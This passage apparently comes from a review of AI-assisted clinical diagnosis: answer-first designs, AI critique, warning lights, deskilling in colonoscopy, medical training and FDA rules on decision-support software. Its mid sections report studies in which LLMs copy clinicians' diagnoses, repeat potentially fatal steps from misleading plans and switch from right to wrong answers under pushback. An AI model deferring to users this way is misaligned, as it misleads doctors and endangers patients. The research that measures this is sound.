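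Their paper makes an argument without testing it in an experiment, and the evidence only partly supports it. Lay people in the skin experiment did follow the AI most when it gave a fluent rationale. Afolabi and colleagues found a related weakness when they had five physicians and ten lay people rate three LLMs' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. But the radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses just as often when they could see the reasoning as when they couldn't, which is hard to reconcile with a general rise in deference.

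Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to explain their outputs. That seems too broad for specialists, who would lose explanations they can check against a scan or a record. Barez and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, that developers keep the reasoning text for communication and monitoring but test its faithfulness before presenting it as an account of how the model works. The case for withholding explanations is stronger when the reader cannot check them, as with a patient examining a mole at home.

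## Ways of working that make clinicians reason for themselves

Clinicians usually see an explanation together with the diagnosis it supports. Some designers have changed the order of the work so that the clinician has to think about the patient before accepting an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The table shows how four of these designs might work for the 60-year-old with chest pain.

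| Design | When it acts | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Before the AI's output appears | Records "acid reflux", then sees the AI's list |
| AI critique | Once the doctor has a list | Reads the AI's objection that reflux does not explain pain spreading to the back |
| Evaluative AI | While the doctor compares possibilities | Sees findings for and against reflux, a heart attack and a torn aorta, with no recommendation |
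| Varying warnings | When the AI's answer appears | Checks harder if a red light marks the answer as doubtful |

### A trial of who goes first

The Stanford and Microsoft trial combined the first two designs. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues wanted to know why doctors with GPT-4 had scored so far below GPT-4 alone in Goh's trial. They suspected that the cause was how doctors used the chatbot, so they instructed GPT-4 to follow a fixed procedure. It analysed the case, then listed its diagnoses and the doctor's in one table, with who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

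Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases from Goh's trial. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using their usual references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers. Their first answers served as the baseline for doctors without AI.

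| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract reports 90% for AI alone, which is the median, rounded from 89.5%. The mean is the fairer comparison with the physicians' scores, and by that measure the AI-first group scored only two points below the AI. In Goh's trial the gap was 16 points.

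Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for this improvement, but it may have had simpler causes. Nearly all the physicians in their trial pasted in the full case, which Goh's participants were not required to do, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. No group pasted the same cases into an ordinary chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much the table and the critique added. The AI-second physicians also got a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores a little even without AI.

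The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly. Everett and colleagues suggest the AI's ideas are more persuasive before a doctor has settled on an answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the result does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

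Physicians sometimes gave up good answers even when they had answered before consulting the AI. After the AI-second group consulted it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Of the 12 falls, 11 were by only one point out of four.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses

GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher running the sessions noticed that it did not always seem to do so. Everett and colleagues therefore checked the AI's list against three diagnoses the physician had entered for the same case, in 58 encounters, half from each group. The AI's list contained all three diagnoses in 48% of encounters when it had seen the physician's answers first, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six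 cases, but the 45-point gap for diagnoses is very unlikely to be chance.

A matching second opinion naturally makes a doctor feel surer, but how much surer the doctor should be depends on how often the AI would also have agreed with a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a doctor's leading diagnosis is right 75% of the time. An AI working independently is right 90% of the time, and when the doctor is wrong, it makes the same mistake 5% of the time. A second AI is otherwise just as good but repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases.

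| | Independent AI | AI that repeats the doctor half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the doctor is right | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees when the doctor is wrong | 5% | 52.5% |
| Chance that the doctor is right, given agreement | 98% | 84% |

When the independent AI agrees with the doctor, the diagnosis is almost certainly right, but about one in six is still wrong when the repeating AI agrees. The doctor also gets fewer warnings from the repeating AI, which gives a mistaken doctor a different answer less than half the time, compared with 95% for the independent AI. Disagreement from the repeating AI is still informative, because it shows that the AI isn't copying the doctor's answer.

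In the AI-second group, 97% of physicians said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list. Some of that confidence probably came from the AI repeating their own ideas.

Everett's trial used a version of GPT-4, and newer models vary a great deal in how much they copy. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed each case alone, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and plan. Seeing an expert's list, which included the correct diagnosis, made the AI's own list 20.4 points more likely on average to include it, though much of this may be copying. Seeing a list that left out the correct diagnosis made the AI 5.4 points less likely on average to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost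 zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Doctors who have missed the diagnosis most need an independent opinion, but seeing their lists made some models less accurate.

The misleading plans also contained steps that could harm the patient. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and counted the harmful steps that a model repeated at least once. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

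Two simple remedies helped. The first was to add a statement to the clinician's notes beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tried it on, this recovered the diagnoses lost to a misleading list and kept the benefit of a good one, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps. The second was to run the same case many times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5% and kept about 73% of the helpful ones, but a hospital would have to pay for the extra runs.

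### Whether the AI holds its ground

An AI critic is useful only if it changes its diagnosis in response to good arguments but not bad ones. Lopez and colleagues tested this by sending each model a clinician's message that disputed the diagnosis it had chosen. The message argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
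|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly everyone, so its agreement at the end of such an argument is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct arguments. A doctor who has noticed something the model missed may be unable to change its answer, so its continued disagreement is not strong evidence that the doctor is wrong.

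Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors get a compliant model's list before telling it anything, and treat a stubborn model as a separate second opinion rather than a partner in discussion. This is sensible, but a doctor can't tell from one conversation whether a model is compliant or stubborn. The hospital would have to test its model, and retest it after each update, because the same model behaved very differently at different reasoning settings.

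### Answering first when the AI fails

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is meant to help them notice when the AI is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that became less accurate during the study. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

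Answering before seeing the AI's advice made no difference to accuracy overall. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The initial answers of the group that answered first did not get significantly worse over the same period, so the decline came from following the AI's advice. In the last block, that group got 52% right, against 65% for the other group. That block is hard to interpret because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

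Schlicker and colleagues told all the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, which may explain much of the result. If a doctor were correct on 75% of the recordings, the AI really were correct on 96%, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 27% of recordings and the AI would be right in eight out of nine of those disagreements. Deferring to the AI was reasonable at the start but became a bad choice as the AI deteriorated, and few participants noticed the deterioration. Only six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly. Instead, the physicians who answered first grew less confident in their own initial judgments.

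The disagreements could have exposed the fault. When the AI was always wrong, the same doctor would have disagreed with it on 75% of recordings instead of 27%. A person listening to one heart sound after another may not keep count, but software that stores the first answers could count the disagreements and alert the hospital. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures. On this view, recording first answers is worthwhile even if it does not protect the current patient.

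Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, separate a clinician's response to disagreement into monitoring (noticing that a judgment may be wrong) and control (doing something about it). They have proposed an experiment on how explanations and cognitive forcing affect these two stages. The distinction applies to the heart-sound study. Physicians who had answered first could hardly miss a disagreement, but to check their answer they could only replay the same recording, much like the radiologists comparing a child's hand with the same textbook. In a clinic, they could order an ultrasound of the heart.

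Other studies also found that doctors who had already answered struggled to tell good advice from bad. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China judged what was wrong with patients' throats before anyone had looked inside, then saw an AI's assessment of the patients' voices. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, and they detected 75% of cancerous or precancerous growths instead of 54%, with only slightly more false alarms.

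In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly by themselves and 82.6% with an LLM. Those who had been right and then received wrong advice kept their answer about 65% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. They also accepted more correct advice when it had a citation (77%, compared with 34% without one). Citations therefore made the LLM more persuasive whether or not it was right, and they can make checking feel unnecessary even though they give physicians a way to check.

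### Evidence without a recommendation

If doctors defer to the software's answer even after forming their own, designers can leave that answer out. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach and called it "evaluative AI". The software shows the evidence for and against each of several hypotheses, so that the doctor can test them, and recommends none. An earlier program, Quick Medical Reference, let doctors test a suspected disease in much the same way.

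If the software examines only the diagnoses that the doctor enters, it won't catch one the doctor has missed. For example, a doctor who enters reflux and a heart attack won't be prompted to consider a torn aorta. The software can add diagnoses, but then it has to choose which to show, and doctors may read its choice or ordering as a recommendation. The radiologists in Spitzer's trial accepted most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it listed five, so a list alone does not make people weigh the alternatives. But that list gave the AI's own opinion, and a neutral comparison might work better.

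Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), propose a more adversarial version, in which the clinician judges between two diagnoses. Either one system presents arguments for both, or two systems present opposing arguments. They designed an experiment with medical students and clinicians that measures accuracy, confidence and whether participants feel the decision is their own, but were still collecting data when they described it. All participants see five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two competing ones, so any improvement on the later cases could come from practice.

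The main objection to these designs is that they leave out the AI's own choice of diagnosis. If the AI would have ranked the right diagnosis first 90% of the time and the doctor picks it from the evidence 80% of the time, some patients get a wrong diagnosis that following the AI would have avoided. Evaluative AI makes most sense where the doctor has information the software lacks, or where the choice depends on what the patient wants.

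### Warnings that vary from case to case

A warning that varies from case to case leaves the AI's recommendation in place and is meant to direct doctors' effort to the answers most likely to be wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), after their first trial had shown that trained physicians were vulnerable to planted errors. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.

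Physicians who got the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This evidence is better than that for most of the other designs, because the trial randomly assigned physicians to get the warnings and tested the warnings against bad advice. Physicians got both parts of the nudge together, so the trial does not show whether the traffic light caused the improvement. The average also does not show whether a red or amber light made physicians doubt sound advice.

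The light was based on the average rating of three LLMs from different families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence. That avoids relying on a model to recognise its own mistakes, but it may have made the test easier than real use, because the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's advice and there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. When an LLM makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a disease looks unusual or the medical literature is misleading, other LLMs trained on much the same text may make it too. The light would then be green, giving the doctor even less reason to check.

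### Whether doctors should assess first

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software, as Bihorac reports. The Columbia and skin experiments give this advice some support, since clinicians in both seemed to defer more when the AI's assessment came first.

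The evidence that going first makes diagnoses more accurate is much weaker. Everett's physicians did no better that way and did worse on the decisions that matter most, and going first did not protect Schlicker's physicians from a failing AI. But Everett's AI-second group both formed their own opinions and showed them to an AI that tended to copy them. Brode's advice requires only that doctors form an opinion. They can write down a diagnosis without telling the AI, or the software can analyse the record in the background and hide its answer until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Bihorac suggests asking vendors to demonstrate roughly this, with the physician and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right, though doctors could still defer too easily once they saw the AI's answer.

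The step also takes time. The AI-second physicians in Everett's trial spent 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a significant difference, but the gap was 92 seconds without the six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The added time would be shorter for a radiologist who looks at the scan anyway and only has to record a result, and longer for a doctor who would otherwise let the AI draft the whole assessment.

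A hospital could reasonably ask doctors to answer before seeing the AI's answer when they have examined the patient or when a missed disease would be dangerous, and show the AI's answer first on routine cases where it has a good local record. It might also want doctors to answer first for reasons besides accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues think that independent assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, suggest that doctors could sharpen their listening by comparing an AI's reading of heart and lung sounds with what they heard themselves.

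## What happens to clinicians' skill and knowledge over time

Asking doctors for their own answer before they see the AI's helps preserve their skills only if using AI would otherwise weaken those skills. An experienced doctor may lose an ability through lack of practice, which is called deskilling, and a student who always has AI available may never develop it. Doctors may also learn something from an AI that nobody knew before.

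### Experienced doctors working without AI again

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

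Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial, using it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from days without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give people time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

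| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on.

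The main objection is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study's second period, including those done with AI, rose to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients, and Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

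The detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it, which could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the endoscopists had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that if doctors in a randomised trial get worse on their AI-free days, the AI will look more useful than it is. The study did not include similar centres that never adopted AI, which could have shown whether detection fell anyway. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it hypothesis-generating.

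A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory result. Yuichi Mori also worked on the earlier study.

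| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while it was on. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced group also had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

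Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore fade once clinicians stop using AI. The different measures could also explain the results. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, so the endoscopists may mainly have missed small growths that the Norwegian measure would not have counted.

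A Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and so performed colonoscopies both with and without it for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and was not randomised. Here too, gains from three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

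The Polish result is thus weak evidence that AI permanently damages experienced doctors' skill, but it justifies a better trial. All three studies concern spotting growths on a video, which is unlike working out why a patient is breathless. A doctor who discusses every difficult case with an LLM might lose a different ability, or lose it faster, and colonoscopy studies cannot show whether that happens.

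### Students who learn with AI

An experienced doctor who gets out of practice at least has a skill to recover. IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a *Guardian* article by Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins. They argue that a doctor who never learned to reason may not be able to learn later. When a senior doctor asked for possible diagnoses, a trainee used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, sometimes with embarrassment. Trainees can now get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, without the struggle.

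In a 2026 preprint that Bihorac describes, Fan and colleagues had three groups of fourth-year medical students in China work through hard cases. One group used an AI that gave them answers when they asked. Another used an AI that gave no answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. The third group had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case.

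| How students had started | Correct diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| With an AI that questioned them | 24.6% |
| With an AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| Without AI | 9% |

Students who had to explain themselves did best, as Bajaj and Sakran would expect. But students who could just ask for answers did no worse than those who had struggled alone, which fits Bajaj and Sakran's argument less well. Struggling may teach little unless someone then points out what the student missed, as the senior doctor does in their example. The study apparently had no group with a human teacher, so it doesn't show how the questioning AI compares with ordinary bedside teaching.

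The figures are also uncertain. A single case can favour one group by chance, for instance if the questioning AI drew attention to a finding that mattered in it. The analysis included only 389 of the 496 randomised students, and the missing 107 could have biased the result if weaker students dropped out of one group more than another. Even in the best group, three-quarters of students got the case wrong. A week is also short compared with the years doctors take to learn to reason.

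A larger experiment on reading scans suggests that AI can teach beginners something they retain, at least briefly, after it is switched off. In *Tool or Tutor?* (He, Li and Puranam, 2025), 336 second-year students at a Chinese hospital learned to judge whether lung nodules were cancerous. Half watched a 25-minute lesson in which the lecturer explained an AI's markings on ten scans, and the other half watched the same lesson without the markings. Each student then judged 30 scans, with or without AI. Students gained 1 to 10 points for a correct answer, depending on their confidence, and lost the same number for a wrong one.

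Among students who took the test without AI, those who had seen the markings in the lesson scored 22 points higher on a scale from −300 to +300. Among those who had the ordinary lesson, students with AI during the test scored 60 points higher than students without it. Students with AI in both the lesson and the test did best. However, students who had AI only in the lesson, or only in the test, missed more cancers than students who never had it, which the total scores hid because these students also raised fewer false alarms. He and colleagues found that both missed cancers and false alarms fell only when students had AI throughout.

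Smaller studies have had mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with software averaged 52 points, those taught by an expert averaged 54, and those who studied alone averaged 38. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, AI-assisted training made students faster at finding tooth decay on X-rays but not significantly more accurate, and it did not harm their unaided reading. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the concern that students who use AI throughout their training will never learn to work without it.

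### Learning a new sign from a model

An opaque model may predict well because it uses something in the data that doctors have never noticed. If researchers can find out what it is and describe it, doctors can then look for it themselves. The best-known example concerns bowel cancer. Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, got from a model to a visible sign in five steps:

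1. They trained a neural network on tissue slides from 3,652 cases to predict how long patients would survive the cancer.
2. They checked whether the network was only measuring what pathologists already record, such as the tumour's spread and how abnormal its cells looked. Those features explained just 18% of the variation in its risk scores.
3. They used a second network to sort small patches of tissue into groups that looked alike, and calculated how much of each patient's tissue fell into each group. These amounts explained 73–80% of the variation.
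4. They looked at the group most strongly linked to high risk scores. Its patches showed clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells, which no longer resemble the tissue they came from, lying next to fat.
5. They asked people to pick out such patches by eye, which they did with 87–95.5% accuracy.

The sign became known as the tumour adipose feature. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) then tested whether pathologists could use it without the model. Two pathologists examined slides from 258 Italian patients and found the feature in 120. At any given time, patients with the feature were about 55% more likely to die than patients at the same stage of cancer without it (95% confidence interval 7% to 125%). The pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread.

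The feature helps predict how a known cancer will develop and does not diagnose it. Tumour cells usually reach the fat by growing through the bowel wall, which the cancer's stage already partly reflects, so the feature may add less than it first appears to. Even so, a pathologist can use this knowledge in a hospital without AI.

The second network's post-hoc explanation may not have closely matched the first network's calculation. That matters much less here than when a doctor relies on an explanation to accept a diagnosis, because L'Imperio and colleagues could test the sign directly on patients once they had a description of it. The sign would have been useful even if the first network had been responding to something else.

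In a more recent example, the AI companies Goodfire and Prima Mente announced in January 2026 that they had examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. They proposed fragment length as a new kind of marker for the disease. Laboratories can measure it without the model, so other researchers can check the claim in new patients. Until they do, the finding is a promising lead, and it comes from two companies with an interest in the result.

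A pattern that AI finds can be new to doctors because it is misleading. The asthma error in the pneumonia models was one such pattern, and researchers recognised it because they knew how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. Experts who can no longer read a slide or question a blood result without help would struggle to tell such a mistake from a discovery.

### Whether lost skill matters if the AI is always there

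Doctors have given up skills before without obvious harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at MetroHealth in Ohio, gave an example at a conference that Tanner (2026) describes in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can treat many of those complications with keyhole surgery too.

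If AI follows the same course, the time doctors spend practising an unaided skill might be better spent on something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change to the use of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is missing, impaired or misleading.

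The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a surgeon doing a keyhole operation still operates, and can see on the screen that a vessel is bleeding. When the software misses an adenoma, it looks like ordinary bowel to an unpractised endoscopist, who therefore has no warning that the old skill is needed.

The table shows how many of 1,000 adenomas both the endoscopist and the software would miss if the endoscopist's unaided skill declined, assuming that the software finds 90% of adenomas and that its misses are independent of the endoscopist's.

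| Endoscopist's unaided skill | Missed with AI on | Missed with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 75% of adenomas | 25 | 250 |
| Finds 60% of adenomas | 40 | 400 |

If the software in this example were unavailable 1% of the time, about nine in ten of the additional misses would still happen while it was working normally, because the endoscopist would have become worse at catching what it missed. People who worry about deskilling often talk about outages instead. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

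If the software were better and found 99% of adenomas, the decline would cause only about 3 additional misses per 1,000, half of them during software failures. Chehade's argument therefore gets stronger as the AI improves, and stronger still if the AI misses only adenomas that no human would find either.

However, someone has to establish that the software finds 99% of adenomas, and that it still does after an update or with a new camera. A laboratory can check the growths that an endoscopist removes, but it never receives the ones that everybody missed. Measuring those requires people who can find adenomas without the software, or waiting years to see who develops cancer. The same problem arises for any disease that only the AI can reliably detect.

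This is a reason to keep some experts who can work without AI, not to require it of every doctor. A hospital could have a few endoscopists regularly work without AI and re-examine a sample of patients or recordings. Doctors who have the skill may still not notice when an AI fails, as Schlicker's heart-sound experiment showed, so hospitals need to compare the AI's results with the experts' systematically. They can do that only while some experts still diagnose well without AI.

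### What hospitals and medical schools are doing

Hospitals have begun to manage skill loss. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before its trainees can use it. Other hospitals are also adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skill and independent judgment, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026).

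Some medical schools have students commit to an answer first and then discuss with a teacher how the AI changed it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 students who had not yet started clinical training. After a lecture on AI's limits, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI and ranked them again. Those whose first rankings were least accurate improved most, but students did not seem able to tell when the AI had helped and when it had misled them. The exercise at least gives teachers a record of what each student thought before consulting the AI, which an essay or case report written with AI does not.

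Many other safeguards are still proposals. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases entirely without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that qualified doctors also practise without AI, on patients or in simulations. They also recommend keeping separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. A hospital that kept only the combined figure could see detection hold steady for years while its doctors' own contribution shrank.

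Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, also wrote to the journal about the Polish study. They want trainee endoscopists to have regular sessions without AI, formal tests of their ability, and lessons on serrated polyps, which are flat growths that are easy to miss and that some detection software does little to help find. They acknowledge that the training guidelines now being prepared are based on little evidence.

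Practising without AI can also be worse for patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 40% of patients with AI and 32% before they had it, so when trainees work without AI, several patients in every hundred could be left with a polyp that the software would have helped to find. Trainees could avoid this by practising on recordings or simulators, or by having a supervisor watch the screen. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI, so AI-free days would probably make little difference to their patients.

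## Who must be able to check the output, and who is liable

In the United States, some diagnostic software avoids regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check its advice. If a patient is harmed, a doctor's liability can depend on whether the doctor checked the advice and what the doctor did next. European law will require human oversight of much medical AI but mostly does not specify who is liable for a mistake.

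### The American test for exempt software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA (2026) lists four conditions in its current guidance, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
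2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

Software that reads mammograms or skin photographs is therefore a device, however good its explanations are, and so is software that advises patients directly. An LLM that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from typed notes could be exempt.

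The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what information the software uses and describing its method, data and test results in plain language. The software should also flag anything missing from the patient's record. One of the FDA's examples, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram by analysing the patient's record, fails this condition. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but clinicians cannot see which facts it used or which mattered most, and cannot tell whether the cases resembled their own patients.

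The guidance does not require an interpretable model. It applies "regardless of the complexity of the software" and accepts a summary of the general approach, such as machine learning. The condition also requires only that clinicians be able to check the output, even if they never do. The physicians in Qazi's trial had the case notes available and still followed planted errors.

Developers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA that it is accurate, so clinicians have the least outside evidence about the software they most need to check.

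### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's earlier guidance (2022) interpreted the third condition strictly. It treated software that gave a single diagnosis, a risk score or an urgent alert as directing clinicians rather than supporting them, and therefore as a device. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought users were more likely to accept the software's output without considering other information when it gave a single answer than when it gave a list of options.

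The law firm King & Spalding objected in its commentary, *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, that the statute contains no such restrictions. The evidence for preferring lists is also mixed. The radiologists in Spitzer's trial accepted wrong diagnoses far more often from a list than from a brief answer.

The 2026 revision relaxed the rule on single answers. The table compares the two versions for software that works from a patient's record and lets clinicians review the basis for its output.

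| What the software gives a clinician | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of options | Exempt | Exempt |
| Single diagnosis | Device | FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" |
| Long-term risk of heart disease | Device | FDA does not enforce device rules in its published example |
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device | Device |
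| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. The agency also has not defined "clinically appropriate". It has only said that it does not intend to enforce the rules, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw that leniency for a product or a whole category.

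The undefined term matters because the software itself may decide that only one option is appropriate. The FDA's example allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the myasthenia case from Qazi's trial, software that wrongly ranked ALS far above everything else would show only ALS, and the doctor would not see the alternative that could have exposed the mistake.

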